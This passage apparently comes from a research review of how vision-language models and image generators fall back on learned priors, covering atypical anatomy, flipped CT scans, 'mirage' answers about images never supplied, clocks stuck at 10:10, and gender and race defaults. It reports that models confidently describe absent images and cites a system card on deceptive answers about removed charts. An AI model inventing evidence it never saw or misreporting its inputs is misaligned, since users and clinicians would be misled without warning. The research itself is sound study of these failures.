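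When Mayer's group asked a more open question, whether an image showed anything atypical, most models answered yes for most of the typical images as well as most of the atypical ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 99 of the 100 atypical images but correctly described the variant in only about a third of those.

Longer reasoning had little effect on accuracy for atypical anatomical images. Across three reasoning settings, the accuracy of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet varied by only 1 to 4 points, and more reasoning did not consistently help. In Alzahrani's test, reasoning before answering raised accuracy by 3.8 points across four models. Vo and colleagues found that accuracy rose to about 40% as reasoning got longer, then declined. The extra reasoning may not have caused the decline, because models may reason longest about the hardest images.

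When Mayer's group allowed the answer "Unsure", the leading models gave it for only 2.5% of the atypical images and 3.1% of the typical ones. Users would therefore have had almost no warning of the errors.

Results conflict on whether worked examples help. Two worked examples, one typical and one atypical, did not close the gap on anatomy, and examples of altered animals did not help in Vo's test. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* reports that examples can help in tests of counting, colour, shape, direction and position.

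Changing the expectation itself had a much larger effect. Mayer and colleagues told three models that an image probably showed atypical anatomy, suggested an atypical answer, and instructed them to depart from it only if they saw direct evidence. GPT-5's accuracy on atypical images rose from 44% to 95%, but the suggested answer was correct for those images, so the rise is weak evidence of what the model could see. The results on typical images are more informative because the suggestion was wrong. GPT-5's accuracy on those fell from 80% to 42%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 81% to 43%, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 67% to 57%.

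The experiment shows that a false expectation set by the prompt can cause a model to answer incorrectly when it would otherwise be right. A mistaken note in a patient's file might have the same effect. However, a statement in a prompt is not a learned prior, and it may be reasonable for a model to rely on what a user tells it.

### Left and right in a CT scan

Models can also rely on textbook knowledge instead of the image when asked about position. In *Your other Left!*, Wolf, Hillenhagen and colleagues (2025) randomly rotated and flipped 4,878 abdominal CT slices and asked four models questions such as whether the liver was to the right of the stomach. Afterward, textbook anatomy matched the image only about half the time, so a model that relied on it would do no better than guessing.

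GPT-4o scored 50.6% on the left-right questions when the researchers marked its answers by what the image showed, and 75.7% when they marked the same answers by standard anatomy. Pixtral, an open model, scored 50.8% and 57.4%.

The researchers then placed letters, numbers or coloured dots on the organs. With letters, GPT-4o reached only about 60% accuracy when the question also named the organs. When the question mentioned only the letters, such as whether A was below B, its accuracy exceeded 85%. Pixtral, which did best with coloured dots, exceeded 75%. Both models could therefore compare positions in a CT slice, and naming the organs apparently made them worse at it.

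Another possible explanation for the left-right results is that the models used "right" as radiologists do, to mean the patient's right, which stays the same when someone rotates the picture. A model that interpreted the question this way would give the textbook answer without ignoring the scan, and removing the organs' names would also remove the ambiguity. The models had instructions to go by the image rather than anatomy, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

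The results for the other two models, Janus Pro and Llama 3.2, show why such tests need a control. Both performed at chance on the CT scans, but they also did poorly when they only had to compare the positions of markers on a blank white background. Their failures on the scans are not evidence of a strong anatomical prior, because they had trouble with position in general.

### Weak perception or a strong prior?

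A model may give a wrong count because it extracts the unusual detail from the image but still answers from its prior, or because it fails to extract the detail and has only the prior to use. Alzahrani and colleagues argue for the first explanation, because poor counting should produce scattered errors rather than repeatedly producing the usual count.

The pattern of errors shows that models fall back on the prior, but not whether they had the visual evidence. Someone with poor eyesight and a sensible prior would also report five fingers when unsure. In Mayer's test, 69% of the medical students' errors matched typical anatomy too, although the students made far fewer errors than the models.

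Perception is certainly a problem. In *CountVideoBench* (2026), models count objects in short videos, and the correct totals take 26 different values across the test. People scored 90.8% on a sample of 104 videos, while the best models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 26.9%. On BabyVision, a test of basic visual skills, no model exceeded 20.5% at counting three-dimensional blocks, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*. But in mid-2026 tests described in Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding*, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 did much better than earlier models, while Google's Gemini models improved less.

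Even in Alzahrani's test, accuracy on altered images fell from 69% when the right count was two to 20% when it was seven or more. A prior alone would not obviously produce that decline. The failure can also occur when a model doesn't have to put its answer into words. Mayer's group asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to draw a box around every finger, kidney or other structure being counted. It drew the right number of boxes for 83.7% of the typical images and 9.9% of the atypical ones.

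Mayer and colleagues also suggest that the models' internal features separate typical from atypical images poorly. For nine of ten questions, the closest typical and atypical images were closer together than the median pair of typical images. This is weak evidence, because the closest of many pairs is usually closer together than a median pair, even if the features separate the groups fairly well.

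Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of the models' vision encoders, and it solved the leg-counting task with 95.26% accuracy. The output therefore contained the information needed to count legs, but the rest of the model may not have been able to use it. Removing the background from all their altered images raised the models' average accuracy from 17.05% to 38.14%. Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything except the parts to be counted, which raised accuracy by 4.3 points. Losing information should not make a subject easier to see, so these gains suggest that recognising the subject triggers the usual answer. However, both edits also draw attention to the part that matters, which could explain some of the improvement.

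Alzahrani's group looked for a similar effect inside the models. Attention weights determine how strongly a model draws on each patch of an image when it produces the next word. Qwen3-VL-8B's attention to the parts it had to count was 35.2% higher on average when it answered correctly than when it answered wrongly. The difference was 19.6% for Gemma 3 4B.

To test whether attention affected the answers, the researchers doubled or tripled the weights on those parts of the image, then rescaled all the weights to add up to one. They did this in 5% to 10% of the attention heads, the components that compute the weights. In some runs, they also excluded the rest of the image from those heads' attention. Accuracy rose in all 14 open models, by an average of 3.3 points.

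The change added nothing to the image, so the gain supports the claim that the models had evidence they were not using. But the gain is less than a tenth of the performance gap between normal and altered images. The figure is also optimistic, because the researchers tried 12 settings per model, reported the best, and used human annotations to locate the relevant parts of the image. The result does not show that underused evidence explains most of the errors.

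The two explanations are compatible, and Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, measured both influences together. They used images that contradict an expectation, such as a pirate with an eagle instead of a parrot on his shoulder, and kept only those for which a model gave the expected answer when it had no image. They then blurred the images or added noise, and fitted this formula to the answers of 11 open models:

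log-odds of the image-based answer = *a* log τ − *bπ* + *c*

Here *τ* = 1/(1 + *σ*²) is the clarity of an image with a blur of width *σ*. The strength of the prior, *π*, is how strongly the model favours the expected answer without the image. The fitted weights *a* and *b* show how much each matters, and *c* is a constant.

For LLaVA-1.5, *a* was 0.31. By this formula, a blur with σ = 8 multiplies the odds of the image-based answer by 0.27, which would lower a probability of 73% to about 43%. Image clarity had a reliable effect in all 11 models, and the prior did in 10. In most fits, the two effects were additive, so a clearer image helped whether the prior was weak or strong. Together, though, they explained only 3% to 10% of the variation between answers.

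The models still chose the expected answer on 18% to 36% of the clear, unaltered images. Sharpening the surprising object did not help, and cropping the picture to show little else usually made the problem worse. This suggests that poor visibility is not the main cause of the errors in these images, where the model has to recognise one object. Perception may matter more in tasks that require finer detail, such as counting fingers or tracing the outline of a kidney.

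Vankadaru and DuTell also changed the 20 attention heads that contributed most to the image-based answer. Disabling them reversed 1.8% to 25.2% of the answers that had followed the image, depending on the model. Amplifying them corrected only 12% to 33% of the answers that had followed the prior. The models used the same pathway when the image and the expectation agreed, so the override does not seem to have a separate mechanism that someone could switch off.

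Newer models still show these effects. Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, scored 96.9% on Alzahrani's normal images and 47.5% on the altered ones. The open model Gemma 4 31B had the highest score on the altered images, at 64.6%. Vankadaru and DuTell also tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, and all three gave the image-based answer less often as the image became less clear. When the researchers cropped the pictures to the surprising object, these models kept the image-based answer 83% to 91% of the time, compared with 30% to 51% for random crops of the same size.

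## Answers about images that were never supplied

When someone asks a model about an image without supplying one, the model has no evidence to update its prior. In Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio is then 1, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds. Many models describe an image anyway, though a sensible response would point out that the image is missing, or at most give a base rate and label it as one.

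*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) introduced the term "mirage effect" for cases where a model confidently describes, or answers questions about, an image it never received. An ordinary hallucination is an invented detail within a real task, such as a false citation in an essay or an extra object in a photograph the model did receive. In a mirage, the model invents the whole image, but its answer may still be right, so checking answers for errors can miss the problem.

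### Two hundred questions without pictures

To measure how often this happens, the researchers wrote a test called Phantom-0. Its 200 questions, such as what type of fracture a chest X-ray shows, cover 20 categories and come without images. They sent the questions to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5 also judged whether each response mentioned a missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The mirage rate, the share of responses that did neither, averaged more than 60%.

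The invented details were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. When the researchers asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

The judge checked only for an admission or a sign of doubt, so it would also have counted an answer from general knowledge that described no picture. Ahmed and colleagues gave the same instructions to a different judge model, whose verdicts agreed well with human labels when the image was blank but less well when the tested model had received the wrong image.

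Prompts strongly affect mirage rates. Researchers often tell models to base their statements on the visual evidence, because this improves accuracy when there is an image. In Asadi's test, this instruction raised most models' mirage rates to between 90% and 100%. In Ahmed's test, which used black or wrong images instead of none, it lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 44.7% to 31.2%. The results may differ because the model in Ahmed's test had some visual evidence to check.

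### How much accuracy survives

Asadi and colleagues also gave models questions from standard test sets without the images. They define a mirage score for each model and test set:

mirage score = (accuracy without images / accuracy with images) × 100%

MicroVQA has 1,042 multiple-choice questions about microscope images. GPT-5.1 answered 61.5% of them correctly with the images and 43.8% (456 questions) without them. Its mirage score, which is accuracy without the images divided by accuracy with them, is therefore 71%. Across four models and six test sets, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average without the images. The averages for individual test sets ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical sets near the top.

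These scores include lucky guesses. If every MicroVQA question had five options, random guessing would be right 20% of the time, which alone would give GPT-5.1 a mirage score of 33%. Without the images, GPT-5.1 kept 57% of its accuracy above that baseline (23.8 of 41.5 points). The effect is larger for VQA-RAD, a radiology set from which the researchers used only yes-or-no questions. A model that scored 75% with the images could get a mirage score of 67% by guessing at random. The high scores on medical sets may therefore be partly due to the format of the questions.

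Models may also remember some questions, because the test sets are public. The researchers named the dataset in their prompts for several sets, including MicroVQA. In their tests on two sets, naming the dataset raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images.

The mirage score measures how much of a test result could have come from sources other than the images. A high score does not show that a model ignores images when it has them. GPT-5.1, for example, gained almost 18 percentage points from the microscope images.

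### A chest X-ray test without the X-rays

The researchers then fine-tuned a text-only model, a version of Qwen2.5 with about 3 billion parameters that cannot process images. They used 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a collection of about 696,000 four-option questions about chest X-rays. On questions held back from training, the model beat all the leading vision-language models in the comparison and exceeded the radiologists' average by more than 10%. The original Qwen model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have seen the test questions.

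The result shows that the text of ReXVQA contains strong clues to the answers. GPT-4o wrote the questions and options from radiologists' reports, without the X-rays (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025, *ReXVQA*). Radiologists reviewed samples for clinical quality, accuracy and agreement with the image, but the paper describes no attempt to answer the questions from the text alone.

About 37% of the questions concern negation, meaning which findings are absent. If reports often rule out a collapsed lung and seldom rule out a curved spine, a model that has learned this can guess which of the two is absent without the image. GPT-4o may also have worded correct and incorrect options differently. Either pattern would be a dataset artifact. In Pal's results, Phi-3.5, a small vision-language model, answered 79.5% of the negation questions correctly but only 36.4% of those about what was present. That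 gap is consistent with an artifact, but absence may simply be easier to judge. Asadi's group did not identify which clues their model used.

General models can use some of these clues without special training. In Ahmed's test, five models averaged 61% on ReXVQA questions without the images, compared with 74% with the images and 25% expected from random guessing.

The result is much weaker evidence about radiology. The human readers were three residents, doctors still training as radiologists, who scored 65.7%, 69.7% and 77.3% on a sample of 200 cases. The text-only model had been trained on 100,000 questions in the same style. Radiologists also have to find out what is wrong with a particular patient, which this model cannot do. If the question and options are the same, it cannot distinguish a patient with a collapsed lung from one without.

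Pal and colleagues called MedGemma's score of 83.8% on the residents' cases a milestone for the medical vision-language model. MedGemma may well have used the X-rays, but its score is not enough to show that it did, because a model can outscore the residents without being given any X-rays.

### Why imagined scans show disease

In another experiment, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose a chest X-ray, a brain MRI, a heart tracing, a pathology slide and a photograph of a mole, without supplying any of them. They repeated each request 200 times. "Normal" and responses without a diagnosis were among the most common answers, but diagnoses of disease together outnumbered them. Frequent diagnoses included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

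Ahmed and colleagues offer an explanation in their Proposition 2. Since ordinary training examples always include the right image, the loss does not depend on how the model would answer without it. Two models that agree on every training example have the same loss, even if, when no image is supplied, one would respond that the image is missing and the other would diagnose a tumour.

The network still has to produce some answer. Suppose it averages over the images that its training data make likely for the question. If *q* is the question, *a* an answer and *v* a possible image, then

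p(*a* | *q*, no image) = ∫ p(*a* | *q*, *v*) p̂(*v* | *q*) d*v* ≈ p(*a* | *q*, *v*\*)

Here p̂(*v* | *q*) is the probability the model assigns to each image given the question, and *v*\* is the most likely image. The model in effect fills in a typical image and answers about that. The approximation on the right holds if the likely images are all similar. Gemini's diagnoses varied from run to run, which suggests that it averages over different images more than it relies on a single typical one.

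The lean towards disease would then come from how images enter the training data. People publish medical images, and ask questions about them, because something is visible in them. Suppose that 1% of the moles people photograph are melanomas, but that a photograph of a melanoma is 100 times more likely to be published than one of a harmless mole. The ratio of melanomas to harmless moles among published photographs is then 100 to 99. A model that filled in a missing photograph from this collection would diagnose melanoma about half the time, although the true rate is 1%.

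Only the claim that the loss does not account for missing images is proved. The averaging step is an assumption, and the selection effect is plausible, but neither group tested it against the training data. Gemini's lean could also come from the request for a "final diagnosis", which encourages naming a disease, or from training that favours caution. GPT-5 tended towards the more cautious option in Mayer's clinical decisions. The lean may not be universal, since GPT-5 answered one Phantom-0 question with a report of a normal chest X-ray.

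Developers can also train models on requests with missing images, and the proposition then no longer applies. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company removed important content, such as images, from some requests and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not complete the task. When asked about charts that had been removed, the reasoning version of GPT-5 gave deceptive answers 9% of the time, compared with 87% for its predecessor, o3. Asadi's group still found high mirage rates in GPT-5 models. The training may not have generalized fully to other kinds of questions, but the two tests also used different graders and settings.

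The improvement was also fragile. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 at first seemed more willing than earlier models to make up answers about missing images, partly because some prompts required a strict output format, such as a single integer, that didn't allow the model to mention that the image was missing. Similarly, Ahmed found that instructing Qwen to answer directly doubled its mirage rate.

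### Guessing and imagining

Asadi and colleagues tested whether a mirage is just a guess from the question. They gave GPT-5.1 three sets of questions without the images, under two conditions. In one, they didn't mention that the images were missing. In the other, they told the model that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess. Accuracy was lower on all three sets when the model was told to guess, which suggests that mirages involve more than guessing. On MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions in 30 subjects, the model did worse in 23 subjects when told to guess, better in five and equally well in two.

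The researchers suggest that when a model is told to guess, it reasons cautiously from what the question states. A model that proceeds as if it had the image may also draw on subtler patterns in the dataset, which the instruction to guess somehow suppresses. Another possibility, based on Proposition 2, is that a description of the image that usually accompanies such a question may contain details that lead to the usual answer. The cause could also simply be the prompt's wording, since small changes to a prompt often affect accuracy. The experiment covered one model and did not examine its internal activity.

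Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked inside two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B, to find out whether something like a mirage also occurs when a model has the image. They labelled an answer mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and not mirage-like if the model, without the image, said that it needed one.

Wording could have revealed the labels, so the researchers rephrased each question four times. Sometimes this changed the label, which gave them pairs of answers with different labels to nearly the same question about the same image. They trained simple linear classifiers on the models' activations for these pairs, then tested them on other answers, half of them mirage-like. The classifiers identified the label correctly 57% to 75% of the time, depending on the model and the set of questions. A classifier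 given only the words of the answers was correct 45% to 67% of the time. The classifiers trained on activations were more accurate in every comparison, but sometimes by only 1 to 3 percentage points.

Classifiers that used the difference between the activations with and without the image reached 71% to 97%. These scores are less impressive than they look, because the labels also came from comparing the model's responses with and without the image. If the two responses are nearly identical, the activations are likely to be similar too.

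The researchers propose that models produce some mirages by answering from the text alone and others by forming an internal representation as if they had seen a picture. Their main evidence is that the classifiers usually did best on VQA-RAD, whose short questions contain few clues to the answer. On average, Ovis assigned the correct answer a lower probability after a VQA-RAD question than after an empty prompt, whereas questions from the other two sets raised that probability. The researchers reason that if the text does not help, the model may be using an imagined image.

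They present this as a hypothesis, and the evidence is indirect. A model may give the same answer with and without an image because the image supports the answer it would have given anyway, so a mirage-like label does not prove that the image went unused. A stronger test would be to change the relevant activations and see whether the mirages stop.

### When an upload fails

Outside a laboratory, a missing image is usually an accident. Suppose someone photographs a mole in a health app and asks about it. The upload fails, so the model receives only the question and a line, added by the app, stating that there is one attachment. The model may describe an irregular border and diagnose melanoma, or it may describe a harmless mole. The first answer could cause needless alarm, and the second could keep someone with melanoma away from a doctor.

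Asadi and colleagues found that models detected missing images more often in chat interfaces than through APIs. But when they added the line "Number of attachments: 1", the chat versions produced mirages at similar rates. The diagnosis experiment with Gemini used the same kind of line, so it is closer to a failed upload than to a user forgetting to attach a photograph.

Neither the answer nor the model's explanation would warn the user, since both can describe the imaginary image in convincing detail. The risk grows when the output passes to another program, or to a doctor who never saw the request. An app can easily check that a file has arrived, but detecting that the file is another patient's X-ray is harder. In Ahmed's test, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered as if the image supported the question for 72% of blank images, 37% of wrong images of the same kind and 25% of unrelated images. Based on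 human labels, the overall rate was 39% instead of 45%, which suggests that these rates are somewhat too high. Larger Qwen models did better, but the largest, with 72 billion parameters, still had an overall rate of 28%. Researchers removed or swapped these images on purpose, and how often uploads fail unnoticed in medical software is unknown.

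## The default clocks and people that image generators draw

An image generator has to choose details that the text request, or prompt, leaves out. A prompt for "a watch" doesn't specify the time, and a prompt for "a surgeon" doesn't specify the person's sex, age or race. Many generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and turn it into a picture in small steps, guided by the prompt. During training they learn which pictures go with which captions, so they tend to fill in missing details with ones that were common in those pictures.

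Ten past ten is as good as any other time when the prompt doesn't specify one, but a clock should show the time the prompt asks for.

A model may draw the default anyway partly because few training captions specify a different time. If nearly every watch in the training images shows ten past ten and hardly any caption mentions the time, a generator that ignores times in prompts has almost the same training loss as one that follows them. Similarly, ignoring the image barely raises a vision-language model's training loss if the text alone is usually enough to predict the answer. The clock studies did not include a count of captions that give a time, but the number is probably small, since Kamath and colleagues found that web captions seldom describe spatial relations.

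### Ten past ten

Clocks make a good test because anyone can check the angles of the hands. For *It's Always 10:10*, Luca Cazzaniga asked 52 models for pictures of three identical clocks in a row. When the prompt gave no time, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67% of the images.

The 20 current models also had to draw clocks showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. Some prompts gave these times in digits, others described where each hand should point, and a third kind added a drawing of three dials with the hands in the right places. Two AI models that were not told the requested times read the clocks, and they agreed on 96% of them.

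| Prompt | All three clocks correct | All three at 10:10 | Single clocks at 10:10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time | – | 69% | 74% |
| Time in digits | 34% | 21% | 25% |
| Hand positions in words | 30% | 18% | 22% |
| Words and a drawing | 75% | 2% | 5% |

Describing the hands in words worked no better than using digits. Two models could not accept a drawing, but among the other 18, the drawing did 37 percentage points better than digits. Some of that advantage may come from the drawing's plain, flat dial, which several models copied and which is probably easier to draw correctly.

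GPT 2.5 Flare and GPT 2.5 Sunburst drew every requested time, with or without the drawing, while Flux.2 Max, Flux.2 Pro and MAI Image 2.5 put every clock at 10:10 unless they had it. With the drawing, MAI Image 2.5 got all nine images right, so it could draw other times but did not do so from text alone.

A model with a strong default can still follow the prompt. Seedream 5 Pro put 24 of 27 clocks at 10:10 when the prompt gave no time, but drew every requested time correctly when the prompt gave the times in digits. Ideogram 4.5 put only 6 of 27 at 10:10, yet none of its nine images was fully correct when it was given times in digits. Each model made only nine images per kind of prompt, but both patterns recurred on a second platform with 18.

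When prompts gave the time in digits, the 20 models together drew the wrong time on 309 of 540 clocks, and only 136 of those 309 (44%) showed 10:10. Much of the failure is therefore difficulty turning a written time into hand angles. In a pilot test, six images included the requested time as printed text, for instance in the date window of a watch, while the hands stayed at 10:10.

*Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test on four older models. Fewer than 1% of the clocks had both hands within 6 degrees (one minute for the minute hand) of the requested position. The average error, as measured by automatic readers, was about 90 degrees, which is what you would expect if the requested time had no effect on the hands.

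They also found that models drew 10:10 more often than any other time when the requested times varied. It appeared in 26.2% of readable clocks from Flux.1, 33.7% from Stable Diffusion 3.5, 47% from Google's Nano Banana and 48% from Flux.2. Flux.1's rate is close to Cazzaniga's 25% for times in digits, although the models and prompts differed.

One of their experiments suggests that balanced data alone would not fix the problem. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on about 10,000 clock images that covered almost every minute of the dial and in which 10:10 was rarer than average. When the captions gave the time as text, accuracy stayed below 1%. With the angles supplied as numbers, it reached only about 10%. When the researchers also showed the model during training where each hand was, accuracy rose to between 63% and 78%, depending on which reader checked the clocks. So the default may persist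 partly because the model cannot effectively turn a written time into hand positions. The perfect scores of the GPT 2.5 models show that newer generators can overcome this.

The usual explanation for the 10:10 default is watch advertising, but this is still an inference. To test it, someone would have to count the times shown in a generator's training images. The count would also show whether the generator draws 10:10 about as often as it appears in those images or more often.

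### Default people and products

Defaults also appear when a prompt mentions a person without specifying race or gender. *Hidden Bias in the Machine* (Porikli and Porikli, 2025) found that Flux-1 drew almost only White babies for "a smiling baby". It drew mostly White men when prompted for a person making pizza, and mostly Asian women for a person making sushi.

In *Beyond the Prompt* (2025), Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues generated 15,000 portraits of hospital staff with six open models and labelled each one by hand as a man or a woman. All 3,000 nurses were women. The table gives the percentage of men among surgeons and paramedics when the prompt asked for a "portrait", a "corporate portrait" or a "beautiful portrait".

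| | Surgeon: plain | corporate | beautiful | Paramedic: plain | corporate | beautiful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HunyuanImage 2.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| HiDream-I1-dev | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 66 |
| Qwen-Image | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 67 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 98 | 99 | 75 | 79 | 94 | 21 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 100 | 94 | 90 | 82 | 72 | 20 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 17 | 67 | 5 | 4 | 37 | 0 |

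The word "beautiful" usually increased the share of women in the images. The effect of "corporate", which the researchers associate with men, was less consistent. It slightly lowered the share of men in both jobs in Stable Diffusion XL, and it lowered the share of men among hospital directors from 72% to 25% in HiDream.

FLUX.1-dev was the exception, drawing mostly women in every job but cardiologist. However, Porikli and Porikli found that Flux-1 drew men 98% of the time for high-income roles such as doctor and chief executive. The two tests used different roles and wording, and possibly different versions of the model, so a default found with one set of prompts may not hold for another.

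Image generators also have defaults for products. In *When Cars Have Stereotypes*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) prompted five models for everyday objects, either with no further description or "for" a particular group. One model made every laptop "for women" rose gold. Two models drew menstrual cups for the prompt "cup for women". The study also checked whether all 20 images made from the same prompt matched on a single feature, such as colour, and they did in 26.6% of checks. Some of these matches are trivial, since the features included whether an object had text on it.

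The researchers compared prompts using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if features occur equally often in two sets of images and 1 if the sets have no features in common. The plain objects were closest to those for middle-aged people (0.222) and White people (0.234), and furthest from those for elderly people (0.302) and women (0.295). The researchers suggest that middle-aged and White people are overrepresented in the defaults. Alternatively, adding "for middle-aged people" may change little because the phrase isn't associated with a particular style.

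### Amplification, and compared with what

Amplification means a model's output is more skewed than some reference. If women make up 40% of an occupation but only 5% of the people in generated images of it, the gap is 35 percentage points.

There are several ways to calculate it. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, subtract the share of women in the workforce from their share in the images, which gives 5 − 40 = −35. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compare distances from an even split:

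amplification = |*G* − 50| − |*T* − 50|

Here *G* is the percentage of women in the generated images and *T* is the percentage in the reference, which for them is the training data. The example gives 45 − 10 = 35, so the two methods agree on its size. The methods can also conflict. Women are 92% of American hair stylists, but Gupta and Brown found only 31% women in images from Stable Diffusion XL. Their method gives a gap of −61 points. The other formula gives 19 − 42 = −23, which would count as a reduction in bias because 31% is closer than 92% to an even split. Seshadri and colleagues therefore left out occupations in which the majority gender changed.

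Gupta and Brown generated 8,000 images of people in 20 occupations with four generations of Stable Diffusion. On average, the share of women was 20 to 31 points below their share of the American workforce. The newest model, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, had the smallest gap, and its predecessor, Stable Diffusion XL, had the largest. But the newest model was no closer than the oldest to an even split between women and men (29.1 points away, compared with 28.9), so whether it is fairer depends on the measure.

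Men were also the majority (57.6%) in images of occupations in which most workers are women. *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), an audit of text descriptions of workers, distinguishes two kinds of distortion. A shift moves every occupation in the same direction, while exaggeration makes mostly male occupations more male and mostly female ones more female. Gupta and Brown's results look largely like a shift towards men, whereas the all-female nurses and mostly male surgeons in Vandewiele's study look like exaggeration.

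The disagreement may come partly from the labels. Gupta and Brown used an automatic classifier, DeepFace, which labelled 40% of the nurses from Stable Diffusion XL as men. Vandewiele's group labelled images from the same model by hand and found no male nurses. The prompts and image sizes also differed, and either Gupta or Brown agreed with the classifier on 48 of 50 sample images. But DeepFace ran in a mode that gives a label even if it finds no face, and a check of 50 images could easily miss a problem with one occupation.

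Comparing generated images with the workforce shows the total distortion, but not how much of it came from the training data and how much from the model. In the example with 40% women in the occupation and 5% in the generated images, suppose the training images show 15%. Then 25 of the 35 points were already in the data, because of who gets photographed and which photographs reach the web, and the model added the other 10. Comparing the generated images with the training images isolates those 10 points. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey, calls this added distortion amplification and gives the example of engineers, who were 25% women in the training images and about 10% in the generated ones.

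Seshadri and colleagues show that even this comparison can mislead. They compared images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with its LAION training images for 62 occupations, and at first found an average amplification of 12.57 points. But the prompts never mentioned gender, whereas 59.5% of the training captions did, and captions mention gender more often when it is atypical for the occupation. Among mechanics, captions mentioned gender for 68% of women and 30% of men.

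Suppose that 250 of 1,000 mechanics in the training images are women. At those rates, 80 of the women and 525 of the men have captions without gender words, so women make up only 13% of this group. A model that draws women 13% of the time when asked for "a mechanic" accurately reproduces their share of this group, but it appears to have halved their share of the training images.

When the researchers compared the generated images only with training images whose captions had no gender words, amplification fell to 8.66 points. Also limiting the comparison to the captions most similar to the prompts reduced it to 4.35 points. For engineers, about 10% of the people in the training images without gender words in their captions were women, the same as in the generated images. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that the model matches its training data quite well. The generated images are still unrepresentative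 of engineers, but most of the problem comes from the data and captions rather than from how the model uses them.

Amplification can also arise after training. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) reports that changing only the sampling settings, which control how a trained diffusion model turns noise into a picture, increased bias in some cases and reduced it in others. The results of an audit may therefore not apply to users whose settings differ from those tested.

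### Asking for diversity

The simplest fix is to specify the desired image in the prompt. Several studies have tested a more general request for diversity. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (Raza, Powers and colleagues, 2025) generated images of five occupations with five models, using neutral prompts and prompts that included a request for diversity.

Asking for diversity made some results more even. Google's Imagen 4.0 drew only women as nurses from the neutral prompt, but 40% women and 60% men when the prompt asked for diversity. Other results moved from one extreme to the other. Grok-2's software engineers and chief executives went from all men to all women. Stable Diffusion XL Turbo's nurses went from all White to all Black, and its teachers from all White to all Asian. DALL·E 3's chief executives became more varied in race, but the share of women rose from 70% to 100%.

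Each prompt had only ten images, so small changes could easily be chance. A generator that draws women 26% of the time would draw ten men in a row about once in 20 attempts. But a change from no women to all women is too large to be chance.

The overcorrection probably occurs because a generator makes each picture separately. A portrait of one person cannot be diverse, so the model may follow the instruction by drawing someone atypical. If it does this every time, it replaces the old default with a new one.

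Choi and colleagues found a similar effect with objects. When they added "avoiding stereotypical styles" to the prompts for some of the most stereotyped cases, the differences between groups fell by 30.9% on average. Just replacing "for" with "designed for" reduced them by 10.6%, so some of the improvement may not come from the instruction. In images from GPT Image-1, cars for men and cars for women became alike, but the images for each group also became more uniform. With Flux.2 Pro, the differences also shrank, but the images for each group became more varied. The two models would have scored about equally on a test that measured only the differences between groups.

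### What should a generator draw by default?

Few people would dispute that a prompt for a woman surgeon should produce a woman, but people disagree about whom to show when the prompt leaves the choice open. Van der Linden's group contrasts two standards from earlier research on image search, which are matching the real population and showing every group equally often.

Images that match the real workforce avoid giving a false impression of who does a job. But van der Linden and colleagues stress that workforce figures describe the present, not an ideal, and that repeating them can make an inequality seem natural. Which figures to match is also unclear. Women make up 22% of surgeons in Gupta and Brown's American figures and 17% in the British figure that Vandewiele and colleagues cite. Choosing a figure for "scientist" is even harder, since about 20% of American physicists are women, compared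 with about 75% of psychologists.

Vandewiele and colleagues want image generators to show equal numbers of men and women in professional settings. Van der Linden's group argues for more balanced pictures, citing research that people who see no one like themselves in a profession are less likely to think it attainable. However, an equal split can hide a real inequality. A preference for diversity can also override evidence, as when Google's Gemini drew people of colour as Nazi soldiers. That prompt specified a historical setting, which limited how the soldiers could accurately be shown.

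Either standard, the real share of women or an equal one, applies only to a set of pictures, because a single portrait cannot be 22% female. If a generator always draws the most common kind of surgeon, each picture is plausible, but together they show a profession without women. To meet either standard, the generator would have to vary the surgeon's gender at random from one request to the next.

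*BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) collected people's ratings of bias in images from five generators and found that established measures agreed with those ratings only partly. Better measures will not settle which standard is right, because that also depends on the image's purpose. An illustration for an article about the shortage of women surgeons should probably show the real proportion, while a careers poster might reasonably show equal numbers. A generator given only the words "a surgeon" has no information about the purpose, so a choice between several versions would serve the user better than any fixed default.

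## Why ordinary tests miss a learned prior, and audits that find it

Developers usually test a model on data they set aside before training. This data comes from the same source as the training data and contains the same artifacts, so a model that relies on an artifact can score as well as one that relies on the evidence.

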